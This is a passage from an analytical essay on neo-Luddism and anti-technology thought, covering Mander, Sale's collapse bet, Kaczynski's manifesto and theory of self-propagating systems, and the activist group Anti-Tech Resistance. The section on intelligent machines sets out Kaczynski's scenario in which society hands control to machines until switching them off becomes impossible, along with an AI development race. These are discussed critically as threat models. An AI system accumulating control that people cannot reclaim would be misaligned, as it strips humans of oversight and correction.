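Mander argued that anyone who accepts nuclear power stations also accepts a scientific, industrial and military elite, because nobody else could run them. Winner quotes this as an example of a technology that requires certain social conditions, and explains how those conditions might spread beyond the power station. As uranium ran out, operators would turn to plutonium, which forms inside reactors. Terrorists or criminals might steal it, so the government would check workers' backgrounds, watch them secretly and tap telephones. If some plutonium went missing, officials would feel justified in suspending ordinary legal protections to get it back. Each step towards a police state would seem a sensible response to the danger, even though nobody had voted for one.

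Solar panels contain nothing that needs this kind of protection. It makes sense to spread them over many roofs, and a village can maintain its own. Their advocates in the 1970s therefore thought solar power suited a democratic and equal society, although they did not claim it required one.

Neither technology has turned out quite as these writers expected. France has produced most of its electricity in reactors since the 1980s and recycles plutonium as fuel, and it is still a democracy. This counts against the suggestion by the environmentalist Denis Hayes, quoted by Winner, that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state. Mander's claim about who runs the power stations has held up better, since small local cooperatives do not operate reactors.

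Solar power has grown enormously without making societies noticeably more democratic. Winner had warned that its effects would depend on the institutions that came with it. Raman's *Can Renewable Energy Artifacts have a Global Politics?* (2021) describes a race to build ever larger renewable projects, which leaves economies and governments much as they were and relies on minerals mined far from the people who use the electricity. 4TU.Ethics' *Does Energy Have Politics?* (2026) cites China, which leads in solar power under a technocratic government. Solar panels, unlike reactors, make local control possible, but they work just as well in a state-owned array.

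### The objection that institutions decide

Like the record of solar power, the history of coal supports the main objection to the neo-Luddites, that a technology's effects depend on the people and institutions that use it. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell, whose work 4TU.Ethics discusses, argued that coal helped to create mass democracy in Europe and North America. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could stop the whole economy by striking, and they used this power to win the vote and the eight-hour day. But Japan, China, South Korea and Taiwan also industrialised on coal and, as the historian Victor Seow's work shows, did not develop democracies of this kind.

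Winner accepts much of the objection and calls it a useful corrective to the idea that technology develops by itself and moulds society to fit. He replies that institutions choose among designs, and that their choices then outlast them. People have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. After that, money, equipment and habit hold the design in place, much as a constitution binds later generations. Friedrich Engels made a similar point in 1872, arguing against the anarchists that workers who took over a cotton mill would still have to keep the hours set by its steam engine.

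The disagreement is then over what a technology requires. The business historian Alfred Chandler held that railways could not run safely and reliably without a hierarchy of managers. Supporters of workers' control pointed to self-managed factories in Yugoslavia and car assembly teams in Sweden. Winner leaves the dispute open. He thinks evidence alone cannot settle it, because people also have to weigh efficiency against other values, such as a worker's right to a say in running the factory. He concludes that some technologies are flexible and others are not, so each has to be examined separately. This position is sensible, but it gives little support to anyone who wants to dismantle six whole families of technology.

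### Mander on computers, genes and robots

Mander's article *In the Absence of the Sacred* (1993), drawn from his 1991 book of the same title, explains that he had planned two books, one about technological society and one about native peoples. He combined them because he thought industrial societies always need more resources and keep taking them from the remote lands where native peoples live.

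Mander believed that computers had favoured large institutions since their invention. Armies, banks and multinational companies can use them on a scale and at a speed that no individual can match, for instance to move huge sums around the world instantly. A writer who edits an article on a personal computer feels more powerful but has lost ground to these institutions. According to Kirkus Reviews, Mander concluded that society would be better off without any computers.

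Mander described space and the genes of living things as the last two wildernesses left to invade. He expected a "postbiological age" of nanotechnology and robotics to follow, and said its advocates did not even pretend to care about nature. Those who alarmed him included Hans Moravec, the head of a robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, who looked forward in *Mind Children* (1988) to intelligent machines that would evolve without human biology. Mander told the Los Angeles Times that the new technologies would bring the complete takeover of nature and "probably the destruction of humanity as well".

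Mander called the new web of large, connected technologies "megatechnology". By the time people notice the harm one machine does, they have built others that depend on it. Cars brought suburbs, paved land and wars over oil, and a country that wanted to give up cars now would have to rebuild its cities. Mander therefore thought it misleading to judge any device by itself.

Stephen Talbott, another critic of computers, admired the book but called its conclusion "crucially, tragically wrong". His *On Being Responsible for Earth* (1995) argues that computers embody our habits of thought, such as a preference for things we can count. People who threw out their computers without changing those habits would build something just as bad, but changing the habits might lead to better computers.

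Research by David Noble, a historian sympathetic to the Luddites, also suggests that computers are more flexible than Mander allowed. Noble compared two ways of automating machine tools that used similar electronics. One recorded a skilled machinist's movements and repeated them, while the other followed a program that engineers could write in an office, which gave managers more control. Large institutions may still gain the most from computers, as Mander predicted, but Noble's comparison suggests that this is partly because they choose the designs.

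### Eight attitudes towards technology

In October 2014 Mander ended a talk in New York with eight recommended attitudes, which he hoped to see codified:

1. Distrust claims about a new technology, since most come from people who sell it, and presume it guilty until its makers prove it innocent. Mander called this the precautionary principle.
2. Judge a technology by its effects on nature and society, and by who gains most, never by its benefits to you.
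3. Give up the idea that technologies are neutral.
4. Remember that each device belongs to a web of megatechnology. A mobile phone, for example, depends on mines.
5. Prefer technologies that serve small communities, such as local solar power, to those that work only on a large scale, such as nuclear power.
6. Reject the saying that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle.
7. Always emphasise the negative, because advertisers leave it out.
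8. Ask whether capitalism, which needs constant growth, can continue on a finite planet.

Mander had published an earlier version with ten attitudes in his 1991 book. GBurch1 (2000) forwarded it to the extropians' mailing list as "anti-tech propaganda", and Photo Arts Magazine's *Nothing Is Sacred* (2013) reprinted it as a comment on that year's privacy scandals. The writer Katie Singer has since recommended the eight attitudes to towns deciding whether to allow a data centre.

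In his 1991 book, Mander wrote that technological evolution leads inevitably to its own next stages, which people can alter only slightly. That is hard to reconcile with his hope of reversing technologies already released, which he said in 2014 would take only public discussion and empowerment.

His advice to emphasise the negative assumes that people already hear plenty about the benefits. In support, he put American corporate spending on advertising at about $200 billion a year, and at $500 trillion between 1945 and 2013. The second figure cannot be right, since 68 years at $200 billion a year comes to less than $14 trillion. Companies do far outspend their critics, so the imbalance he complained of is real. But people who hear only about the harms are no better placed to make the complete assessment he also wanted.

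### Sale's bet on collapse

In January 1995, Kirkpatrick Sale smashed a computer with a sledgehammer at a forum held by *Utne Reader*. *The Luddites are Back* (Bauerlein, 1996) describes the performance. Sale had only four minutes to speak, and he told *Wired*, in a passage that Elon University reprints, that he thought smashing the computer was a better statement than anything he could have said.

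That year he also published *Rebels Against the Future*, a history of the Luddites. In its last pages he predicted that society would collapse "within not more than a few decades", as Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's 25 year bet with a neo-Luddite has been decided* (2021) recounts. Sale thought that the scale and speed of technological civilisation destroyed the living systems it depended on. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, asked him in an interview for a date. Sale was taken aback because he had never set one, but he settled on 2020, and Kelly bet him $1,000 that he was wrong.

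Kelly (2021) records the terms of his bet with Sale in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*. Sale named three signs of collapse. The dollar, the yen and the mark would become worthless, in a slump many times worse than the Depression. The poor would rise up against the rich, both within countries and between them. Environmental disasters would make whole continents unlivable. Australia would become so because of the hole in the ozone layer, and Africa because of new diseases. Kelly bet that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to a convergence of all three. William Patrick, who had edited books by both men, held their cheques and judged the result.

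Patrick gave his decision on 31 December 2020. He awarded the environmental round to Sale, citing fires, floods, melting ice and the warmest year on record, and the economic round to Kelly, because the main currencies were sound and share prices were high. After weighing riots and wars against the growing middle classes of China and India, he called the contest between rich and poor a toss-up with a slight edge to Sale. Because the bet required all three disasters together, Kelly won, though Patrick called it "a squeaker". Sale told *Wired* that he could not accept that he had lost, and Kelly called him a cad, according to Rad Geek People's Daily's *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* (2021). Sale did not take up Kelly's offer of a double-or-nothing bet on 2045.

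The ruling was generous to Sale, since neither the worthless money nor the unlivable continents he had forecast came about. The ozone hole was a particularly poor example for a neo-Luddite, because governments had agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that caused it. The ozone layer has begun to recover because of the kind of piecemeal regulation that Glendinning considered inadequate.

Sale lost the bet, but that does not refute the argument that technologies are not neutral. If computers strengthen large institutions, as Mander believed, they might make an unjust society more stable. Kelly also expected today's technological solutions to cause most of the problems of the next 25 years. He bet that people would keep finding new solutions, and he thought Sale had underestimated their ability to find them.

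### Money, meetings and advertisements

The movement had one rich backer, Doug Tompkins, who founded the outdoor-clothing company The North Face and co-founded the fashion company Esprit. He set up the Foundation for Deep Ecology, where Mander worked as a programme director. When the critics first gathered in San Francisco in 1993, the farmer and writer Wendell Berry shouted "I am a Luddite!" Glendinning, in *I am a Luddite*, recalls that everyone laughed with relief, because the word had been an insult for so long. The group later held five-day meetings with titles such as "Mega-technology and Development". She names 18 members, among them Winner, Sale, Vandana Shiva and Sigmund Kvaløy, a Norwegian philosopher close to Naess.

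Stephanie Mills, another member, edited the discussions into a book, *Turning Away from Technology*. In its foreword, "In Defense of the Living Earth", the historian Theodore Roszak describes neo-Luddites as mainly academics and writers, and sums up their programme as "scale down, slow down, decentralize, democratize". He admits that some of them flew to the conferences in a Boeing 747 and wrote their critiques on word processors. He is grateful for the new surgical techniques that saved his life, and he thinks some of his colleagues would trust humanity with little beyond water wheels and windmills.

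The 1996 meeting in Barnesville had a more rural character. Scott Savage, who edited a hand-set magazine called *Plain*, organised it as the Second Luddite Congress and hoped to transform industrial society without confrontation. His circle urged people to travel to its gatherings on foot, by buggy or by train. By then the press had linked neo-Luddism with Kaczynski, and Sale had written that he and Kaczynski "share a great many views", though he thought Kaczynski's manifesto was badly argued.

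Advertising probably brought the movement its largest audience. The Sun magazine notes that Mander had written many full-page newspaper advertisements for environmental campaigns. The Turning Point Project, a coalition of more than 50 non-profit groups, also used full-page advertisements, running a series in the *New York Times* in 1999 and 2000. BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, objected to one on genetic engineering and complained that a page in reply would cost $81,000.

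The advertisement of 28 August 2000 attacked "techno-utopianism" and asked of new technologies from eugenics to robotics, "When did we okay these?" Its three paragraphs on nanotechnology cited Bill Joy's fear of escaped self-copying machines. *Alarms about techno utopianism*, from the pro-nanotechnology Foresight Institute, found those paragraphs reasonably accurate. *Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again*, from the libertarian magazine Reason, objected that the advertisers blamed cars for pollution but forgot the horse manure that once filled the streets. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) wrote on the extropians' mailing list that the group behind the advertisement seemed to be the first antitechnology organisation aimed specifically at the singularity, since it opposed genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI together.

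Mander later organised meetings through the International Forum on Globalization, a group better known for opposing free-trade agreements. It held a teach-in on technology at Hunter College in New York in February 2001. In 2013 he and Tompkins helped lead a private three-day seminar in San Francisco called "Techno-Utopianism: Killing the World". Gagnon (2013), a campaigner against weapons in space, counted about 30 participants. The lawyer Andrew Kimbrell warned them that nanoparticles were getting into rivers and the brains of fish. The journalist Gar Smith said that radioactive water from the Fukushima nuclear disaster would reach the American west coast in five years and end its fishing industry. Only harmless traces arrived, and the fishing continued. Eileen Crist, who taught at Virginia Tech, admitted that the participants had no compelling alternative to offer her students.

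The largest of these events for which there are figures took place at Cooper Union in New York on 25 and 26 October 2014. *Utopian Conference in NYC Oct 25 & 26* (Eckhardt, 2014) lists 45 speakers, including Shiva, Winner, Sale, Bill McKibben and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Two-day tickets cost $75, or $25 for students and pensioners. Mander counted 50 speakers over 22 hours. When a friendly *New York Times* reporter asked whether he would invite the other side, he refused because people heard from it every day. One of the speakers complained in Resilience's *Piercing the technology bubble* (2014) that the programme had no panel on law or regulation, and argued that reformers could not ignore Congress.

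Many of the same people attended the meetings of the 1990s and the teach-in of 2014, which suggests a core of a few dozen writers and campaigners. They could reach large audiences but had trouble persuading them. Glendinning told the Los Angeles Times that radio stations used to invite her only to make fun of her. In one broadcast she debated Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. When she described a 36-year-old electronics worker who had died of cancer after exposure to chemicals, Minsky replied that it didn't matter.

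Glendinning remembers the movement rising quickly and burning out. Most members got a computer and a mobile phone, some won grants for narrower work, and more than one advised the others, for strategic reasons, to stop talking about technology. In his mid-1990s survey of neo-Luddites (hosted by The Anarchist Library), Sale could name few groups that had slowed a major technology. The most successful were the opponents of nuclear power, who held mass marches, went to court, and could remind the public of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while critics of computers had no comparable disaster to cite.

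## Kaczynski's case that the technological system cannot be reformed

Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who lived in a cabin in Montana, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. The FBI arrested him in 1996, and he died in a federal prison in June 2023, apparently by suicide, according to Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023).

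Kaczynski argued that modern technologies form a single system, that reformers cannot make it compatible with freedom, and that the only way out is to destroy it. He thought nobody could keep some of these technologies and discard others, as neo-Luddites wanted to do by dismantling computers and nuclear power stations but keeping community solar panels.

The Washington Post printed Kaczynski's manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), on 19 September 1995. He signed it FC and had threatened to send another bomb "with intent to kill" unless the Post or the New York Times published it. His lawyers later presented his beliefs about technology as symptoms of mental illness. But the political scientist James Q. Wilson, whom the manifesto cites as an eminent social scientist, found its argument subtle and carefully developed. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, quotes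 Wilson and concludes from Kaczynski's journals and letters that he sincerely believed the ideas he published.

### What he meant by freedom

Kaczynski believed that people need goals that take real effort, and need to reach them reasonably often. He called this the power process. Hunters and gatherers satisfied the need by getting food and shelter. Industrial society makes survival easy, so people turn to "surrogate activities" such as sport, hobbies and scientific research, which he thought were poor substitutes. They also depend on large organisations they cannot influence. To Kaczynski, freedom meant that individuals and small groups controlled the circumstances of their own lives.

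Fleming found that Kaczynski had not heard of Naess or Sessions until after his arrest, though many people took him for a radical environmentalist because the manifesto offers "wild nature" as its ideal. He saw nature as a violent struggle for survival, and valued it largely as a place where people could live without supervision. In a 2004 letter he wrote that he preferred land ravaged by logging or mining to a national park, because a person could hunt small animals and build a shelter on the ravaged land.

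*The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019) rejects Kaczynski's theory as a whole because it relies on "highly implausible philosophical premises". Anyone who values health and a long life above this kind of independence will find much of his complaint unconvincing. But he could be right that people cannot control the technological system even if he was wrong about freedom.

### Good parts and bad parts

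Kaczynski's main example in *Industrial Society and Its Future* is medicine. Doctors rely on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computing, and on equipment that only a rich industrial economy can produce. A society that wants modern medicine therefore has to keep the rest of the system. Mander's idea of megatechnology is similar, but Mander still thought the public could reject particular machines.

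Kaczynski's example of medicine shows that it depends on many other technologies, but not that they all depend on one another. Hospitals need electricity but could run without television or nuclear weapons. Many countries have banned asbestos, and the rest of their industry has carried on. Kaczynski's claim is much stronger for technologies that almost everything else uses, and he sensibly asks readers to imagine what would happen if someone eliminated computers.

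Kaczynski adds that medicine would do harm even if people could separate it from the rest of technology. If doctors cured diabetes, he argues, people with a genetic tendency to the disease would have as many children as anyone else, and the genes would spread throughout the population. After the same had happened with many other diseases, governments would have to introduce eugenics or engineer people's genes. This is poor biology. When natural selection stops working against a gene, the gene stops getting rarer, but only chance or new mutations will make it more common, and that usually takes a great many generations.

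His argument about genetic engineering is better. Few people would refuse a treatment that prevents a hereditary disease, and each such treatment does good, but a long series of them would turn human beings into manufactured products. A code of medical ethics would not prevent this, because whoever wrote it would impose their own values on everyone else's genes. Even a democratic vote would impose the majority's values on the minority. Only a complete ban would protect freedom, and he thought the benefits were too tempting for any technological society to keep one. He expected that within a few centuries neither humans nor other important organisms would exist as we know them.

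This is the deep ecologists' fear that a designed fish will replace the wild salmon, extended to people. It is less clear that people would lose freedom. Nobody chooses their own genes, whether chance or a doctor selects them, and someone born without a painful disease may have more control over their life. Kaczynski's objection makes the most sense when the state or an employer chooses the genes, for instance to make people more obedient.

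### How small compromises add up

Kaczynski compares technology and freedom to two neighbours with equal amounts of land. The stronger one demands a piece of the other's land, then offers to settle for half of what he asked, and the weaker one gives in. After enough of these compromises, the stronger neighbour owns all the land.

Cars are Kaczynski's best example. At first they took nothing from people who preferred to walk, and gave drivers a new freedom. Then traffic grew, and governments introduced licences, insurance and traffic laws. Cities spread out until most people lived too far from work and shops to walk there, so cars were no longer optional for them.

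He gives several reasons why the process runs in only one direction:

- People and institutions come to depend on each invention, and can give it up only for something more advanced.
- New threats to freedom arrive so quickly, and in so many places, that opponents cannot fight them all.
- Scientists enjoy their work and keep going, while reformers tend to relax after a victory.
- Laws eventually break down, but the knowledge of how to do a thing remains.

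This account explains why people might accept, step by step, a world they would have rejected if offered it all at once. But Kaczynski mostly leaves out the freedom people gain. A car can get someone stuck in traffic, but it can also help them leave an unhappy village. People can also recover part of what they gave up, as some cities have shown by closing streets to cars. Kaczynski could reply that cities usually do this by building other technology, such as trams and railways.

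He also thought a revolution would be easier than reform. Few people will devote their lives to restricting genetic engineering, he argued, but many will make great sacrifices for the promise of a new world. He cited the French and Russian revolutions as evidence. They show how much commitment a revolution can inspire, but the revolutionaries in both countries were fighting governments rather than technology, and the new Soviet government went on to industrialize rapidly.

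### What he took from Ellul

In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist and Protestant thinker Jacques Ellul argued that modern life is subject to "technique", his term for the search for the most efficient method in every activity, including administration and education. Machines are only one result of that search. According to UnHerd, a study by Fleming traced Kaczynski's ideas mainly to Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman.

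The idea that technology is one system comes largely from Ellul. *Ellul and Technique* lists autonomy, unity and self-augmentation among the features he attributed to technique. In a 1983 essay, he argued that it mattered little whether people learned to use a particular technique "rightly", since each technique belongs to the whole. The Frailest Thing's *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics* (2018) also excerpts this essay.

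In the same essay Ellul wrote that the technical system could not yet correct its own errors, but that it might be starting to develop this ability. Kaczynski's later theory rules that out. The two men also disagreed about what to do. Kaczynski wrote to Ellul, but Mosaic notes that Ellul never became an anti-technology radical. Even a hostile critic, in Reason's *The Technological Society*, thought Ellul would rather change people's attitudes than join a revolt. Kaczynski later complained that many people read Ellul, Sale or his own manifesto as "merely a kind of therapy", because the reading relieved their unhappiness with technology without making them act.

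### Intelligent machines

In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski also considers what would happen if computer scientists built machines that did everything better than people. He thinks people would let the machines make one decision after another because the results were better, rather than deliberately hand over power or have it seized from them. Eventually society would become too complex for people to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy later quoted this passage.

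Alternatively, a small elite might keep control of the machines and no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite could exterminate the rest of humanity, and a more humane one could lower the birth rate until the rest died out. A kind elite would keep everyone healthy, find them hobbies and treat anyone who became dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought people in this last society might be happy, but he compared them to domestic animals.

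Kaczynski was pessimistic even if AI failed. He still expected machines to take over the simpler jobs while employers demanded more training and obedience from everyone else. People might end up shining each other's shoes, which he called a contemptible way for the human race to finish.

Kaczynski's account of growing dependence is the most persuasive part of the manifesto, because it requires neither a malfunction nor an evil machine. It does assume that people will lose the ability to manage without the machines, yet airlines, for example, still pay to train pilots to land by hand. Kaczynski needed to explain why organisations would give up such precautions, and in his later work he tried to do so with a theory of competition.

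### Self-propagating systems

In 1995 Kaczynski conceded that self-interest might eventually force the technological system to deal sensibly with environmental problems, but he later decided that the system would destroy itself. He explained why in a 2011 draft, *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself*, which became the second chapter of *Anti-Tech Revolution* (Kaczynski, 2020), first published in 2016.

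A self-propagating system is one that tends to promote its own survival and propagation, either by growing or by producing new systems with some of its traits. Wolves and wolf packs are examples, as are nations, corporations, churches and political parties. A group can propagate itself without any of its members intending this. Kaczynski states seven propositions about such systems, from which his argument runs as follows:

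1. Where conditions are rich enough, self-propagating systems arise, and natural selection gives them increasingly sophisticated ways to survive.
2. In the short term, selection favours systems that pursue immediate advantage with little regard for later consequences.
3. Systems that belong to a larger system come to depend on it and on the conditions inside it.
4. Some human groups expand as far as transport and communications allow, which now means across the whole world.
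5. Power becomes concentrated in a fairly small number of global systems, such as superpowers and large corporations.
6. These systems use modern technology to compete for immediate power, and push conditions on Earth beyond the limits within which complex life can survive.

He illustrates the second step with several small kingdoms in a forest. A kingdom that clears more trees can grow more food, feed more people and raise a larger army. Any kingdom that spares its trees loses to its neighbours. The reckless kingdoms take over the region, and they all collapse when the deforestation causes an ecological disaster.

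Kaczynski considers the objection that millions of cells cooperate in an animal's body. He replies that this cooperation evolved through hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, with natural selection acting on huge numbers of animals, whereas he expects only dozens or perhaps hundreds of plausible contenders for world power. When small societies were isolated, one could ruin itself and others would survive. Now, he argues, the failure of a single global system can disrupt all the others, so trial and error is likely to end after only a few errors.

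Kaczynski also borrows from researchers who study industrial accidents. They find disasters most likely in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part spreads quickly to the rest. He thinks fast transport and communications have made the whole world such a system. He suggests the same process may explain why astronomers have detected no radio signals from other civilisations, since any that became advanced enough would have destroyed themselves.

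Kaczynski admits that he has gone "out on a limb" and cannot prove his propositions. The third is the easiest to accept, since few modern companies could survive without modern industry. The second depends on timing. The careful kingdom loses only if its neighbours attack before their own land fails, and if it cannot find allies or make a treaty. Some organisations also survive for centuries partly because they plan ahead, such as the Catholic Church, which has outlived most of the states that once threatened it.

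The fourth step does not fit some of history well. Kaczynski thinks the old empires probably stopped growing and became unstable because they had reached the limits of their transport and communications. But the British and French empires broke up after 1945, just as aircraft and telephones were making distant colonies easier to reach. Superpowers and multinational companies did expand in the same period, so his claim that power becomes global is better supported than his explanation of what limits it.

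His reply about the animal's body also creates a difficulty for him. He says selection among a few dozen global systems will be too inefficient to make them good at surviving. If so, it may also be too inefficient to eliminate every government or company that restrains itself. He could answer that most governments and companies became reckless earlier, when there were more competitors. But then their recklessness comes from history and habit, and people have sometimes changed behaviour of that kind.

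### Treaties, laws and rival AI developers

Treaties are the best evidence against the theory. Kaczynski accepts that the 1987 ozone agreement was "a clear success", but he attributes this to the chemicals mattering little to the economy and manufacturers being able to find substitutes. Fossil fuels are central to every industrial economy, so he expects whatever governments do about them to be too little and too late.

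This is a reasonable distinction, but it weakens his conclusion. If governments can cooperate when the cost is low enough, people can make more agreements possible by developing cheaper substitutes. He also points out that the leading powers have failed to eliminate nuclear weapons. But they have cut the number of warheads by more than four-fifths since the mid-1980s, even though each side had a strong short-term reason to keep its own.

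Kaczynski gives three reasons why world peace would not last, whether it came from a treaty or the victory of a single power. The world would still be complex and tightly coupled. Groups that had united against an outside enemy would turn on each other once that enemy was gone, as Benjamin Franklin observed of political parties. And new groups would keep arising to challenge the old ones, as drug cartels have done in Mexico. These are good reasons to expect conflict, but conflict doesn't have to be ruinous. In most countries, for example, rival companies compete under laws that prevent them from attacking each other.

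Kaczynski expects companies to get around environmental laws by persuading the public that keeping jobs means accepting pollution, or that the laws would let a foreign rival get ahead. Companies do use such arguments, but many countries have passed and enforced clean-air laws anyway. He has shown why regulation is difficult and often late, but not that it must fail.

People worried about AI safety describe a problem much like the one facing the forest kingdoms. A developer or country that slows down to make its systems safer may lose ground to a less careful rival, so it is reluctant to slow down alone. In 1995 Kaczynski mocked Americans for fearing that the Japanese would overtake them, and called nationalism "a great promoter of technology". But most people who worry about an AI race want governments to agree on common rules, and hope that having only a few developers will make these easier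 to enforce. Kaczynski thought any such agreement would eventually break down.

### A collapse without a date

Kirkpatrick Sale bet $1,000 that society would collapse by a specific year, and lost. Kaczynski gives no date in *Anti-Tech Revolution*, saying only that the technological system will collapse in the "not-too-distant future". He had been more specific in the manifesto, where he expected the struggle to end in 40 to 100 years, between 2035 and 2095, with either the breakdown of the system or its control over human behaviour. That forecast would clearly be wrong only if neither had happened by 2095.

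Kaczynski believed that the collapse would probably leave the Earth uninhabitable for complex life, perhaps as hot as Venus, though he conceded that this "remains unproven". One of his own examples suggests a less extreme outcome. About 56 million years ago, the atmosphere gained roughly as much carbon dioxide as people would add by burning all known reserves of fossil fuel. Temperatures rose by about 5°C, but there was no mass extinction. Kaczynski replied that the gas probably built up over thousands of years, while people are adding it much faster and harming living things in many other ways. He also thought solar panels would spread until they left sunlight only for crops.

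These are good reasons to fear serious damage. But he can predict the death of nearly all complex life only if he also assumes that people will exploit every new resource they discover and never learn to do less harm, which the theory of competition was supposed to prove.

### Why he thought immortality would fail

Kaczynski wrote the last part of the chapter against people like Kurzweil, whom he calls "techies". In *The techies' wet-dreams*, Kaczynski (2016) considers three ways they hope to live forever: preserving their bodies, merging with machines, or copying their minds into computers. He doubts the third will ever work, but assumes for the sake of argument that all three will become possible within decades.

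He objects that governments and companies look after people only as long as it benefits them. They now support many who cannot work, such as the very old, because they still need workers, who would be outraged to see people abandoned as soon as they grew old or ill. Once machines do all the useful work, he argues, there will be no workers to object. Machines are also cheaper to keep than people, and competition will favour organisations that get rid of people, perhaps gradually to avoid a rebellion.

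In Kaczynski's argument, the machines would only have to make better technical decisions than people do, not write music or hold a conversation. He doubted that the leading organisations would ever need machines with general intelligence, and so doubted that they would invest enough to build them. That doubt now looks mistaken, given how much companies and governments spend on the attempt, but his argument does not depend on it.

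Kaczynski argued that merging with machines would not save anyone for long, because competition would remove every part of a person that needed more resources than its replacement. Love, compassion and the desire for freedom would be among the first to go. The same would happen to minds copied into computers. Even the altered minds would mostly lose out to others, just as nearly all species that ever existed have died out without living descendants, and this would happen sooner if technology sped up as Kurzweil expects. A singularity that was good for people would require someone to control this competition, which Kaczynski thought impossible. Like Zimmerman, he saw belief in such a singularity as religious, and he called that belief "Technianity".

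This is a serious problem for anyone who expects greater intelligence to bring a good future by itself. Kaczynski shows that people could be displaced without any machine hating them. But he treats organisations as if they had no owners, voters or laws. Citizens who still controlled their government could tell it to support them after they stopped working, as they already do with pensions. They would have to secure that control before machines made their labour worthless, and defend it against less generous rivals. Kaczynski's evidence that they would fail is mostly newspaper reports of job losses and cuts to pensions and benefits, and he admits that these losses and cuts might rise and fall.

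### Would a revolution escape the competition?

A country that gave up modern technology could be overpowered by rivals that kept it, like the kingdom that spared its trees. Kaczynski recognized this in 1995 and wrote that the revolution had to be worldwide because dictators might otherwise take over. He accepted that risk because he thought the difference between a democratic industrial society and a dictatorship was small compared with the difference between having industry and having none. But a worldwide revolution would require people in rival countries to cooperate against their short-term interests, and he considered such cooperation hopeless as a way to limit carbon dioxide.

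Kaczynski hoped that a crisis would first weaken the system, and that revolutionaries would then destroy the factories and burn the technical books before anyone could rebuild. He distinguished technology that a village can maintain, such as a water wheel, from technology that needs a large organisation, which he argued can disappear. After the Roman Empire fell, craftsmen still knew how to make steel, but the aqueducts decayed and nobody rebuilt them. A few local craftsmen could not make a refrigerator without factory parts, copper wire and a supply of electricity.

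This partly answers the objection. Groups would still compete after the revolution, but without fast transport none of them could ruin the whole planet. However, by Kaczynski's own first proposition they would develop better ways of competing, and whoever restored a little industry would have an advantage, so at best his revolution would postpone the problem. Kaczynski thought rebuilding would take centuries, and that there was no use worrying about events 500 or 1,000 years away.

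Kaczynski acknowledged that many people would die in a sudden breakdown of the technological system, because the world could not feed its population without advanced technology. He argued that a later collapse would kill even more. This argument justifies bringing the system down only if it is going to collapse anyway, and he had not shown that it will.

### Anti-Tech Resistance and the legal wing

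Some of Kaczynski's admirers have turned to violence, but others promote his programme with publications and protests. The American writer John Jacobi, for instance, reviewed *Anti-Tech Revolution* sympathetically and found its argument that nobody can rationally steer a society "irrefutable".

The most active group of this kind is Anti-Tech Resistance (ATR), which began in Rennes, France, in 2022 and has most of its members in Europe. It wants to bring down the technological system through a cascade of failures and return to pre-industrial technology. It works openly and is known only for legal activism, although its blockades fit that description only loosely. Members also run workshops, debates and social media accounts, which they use to recruit abroad.

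ATR has often targeted AI. On 20 November 2024 it blockaded European Cyber Week, a conference in Rennes, because the event supported military and civilian AI. In February 2025, as governments prepared for the AI Action Summit in Paris, ATR held a counter-summit. It also disrupted another counter-summit, organised by the philosopher Éric Sadin, because he had invited the mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo, whom ATR accused of favouring AI, and Hidalgo cancelled her talk.

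On 26 April 2025 members interrupted ChangeNow, an environmental summit, and accused its organisers of promoting false solutions. That September they joined the French protest movement Bloquons Tout ("Block everything") and its blockades. In November they demonstrated in London against the British government's plans for digital identity, and held a conference there the next day.

ATR says it belongs to neither the left nor the right, so that it can concentrate on destroying the technological system. This closely follows the advice of Kaczynski, who wanted revolutionaries to have no other goal and warned them against working with leftists, who he thought would keep technology as a source of power. In France, left-wing, environmental and anti-fascist groups have called ATR reactionary, and some object that it neglects other forms of oppression.

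Kaczynski might have objected to most of ATR's known actions, which have each targeted a particular conference, summit or government plan. He thought that campaigns against particular evils were counterproductive because they distracted people from the system as a whole. But he accepted that a movement could use such campaigns to find recruits and gain experience, and he wanted it to build a small, committed core while it waited for a crisis. By that standard, ATR could believe its strategy was working even if it stopped no technology for decades.

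## Campaigns for moratoria on biotechnology and nanotechnology

For more than forty years, precaution campaigners have worked through courts, regulators and treaty meetings to restrict individual technologies, the kind of campaign that Kaczynski dismissed. They usually demand a moratorium, a halt to research, release or sale until governments take a specific step, such as writing safety rules. The results of these demands can be checked, and some of the campaigners' predictions are now old enough to test.

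### Rifkin's lawsuits

Jeremy Rifkin, who had organised protests against the Vietnam War, ran a small Washington group, the Foundation on Economic Trends. In *Algeny* (1983) he argued that genetic engineers were learning to see living things as information to rearrange, and that people who saw plants this way would eventually see children this way too. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould dismissed the book as anti-intellectual propaganda. Rifkin also objected to companies owning life, and in 1980 his organisation asked the US Supreme Court to reject a patent on a bacterium engineered to break down oil. The court allowed the patent, five to four, and companies have since patented engineered seeds and animals.

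Rifkin had more success with *Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium that lives on leaves and carries a protein around which ice crystals form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the gene for this protein. They wanted to spray the altered bacteria on potato plants to crowd out the ordinary kind and protect the crop from light frost. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which oversaw such research, approved the test in 1983.

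Rifkin sued under a law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. He had to prove only that the NIH had not studied those effects properly, not that the bacteria were dangerous. One open question was whether the ordinary bacteria help rain to form when wind carries them into clouds. If they do, replacing them over large areas might change the weather.

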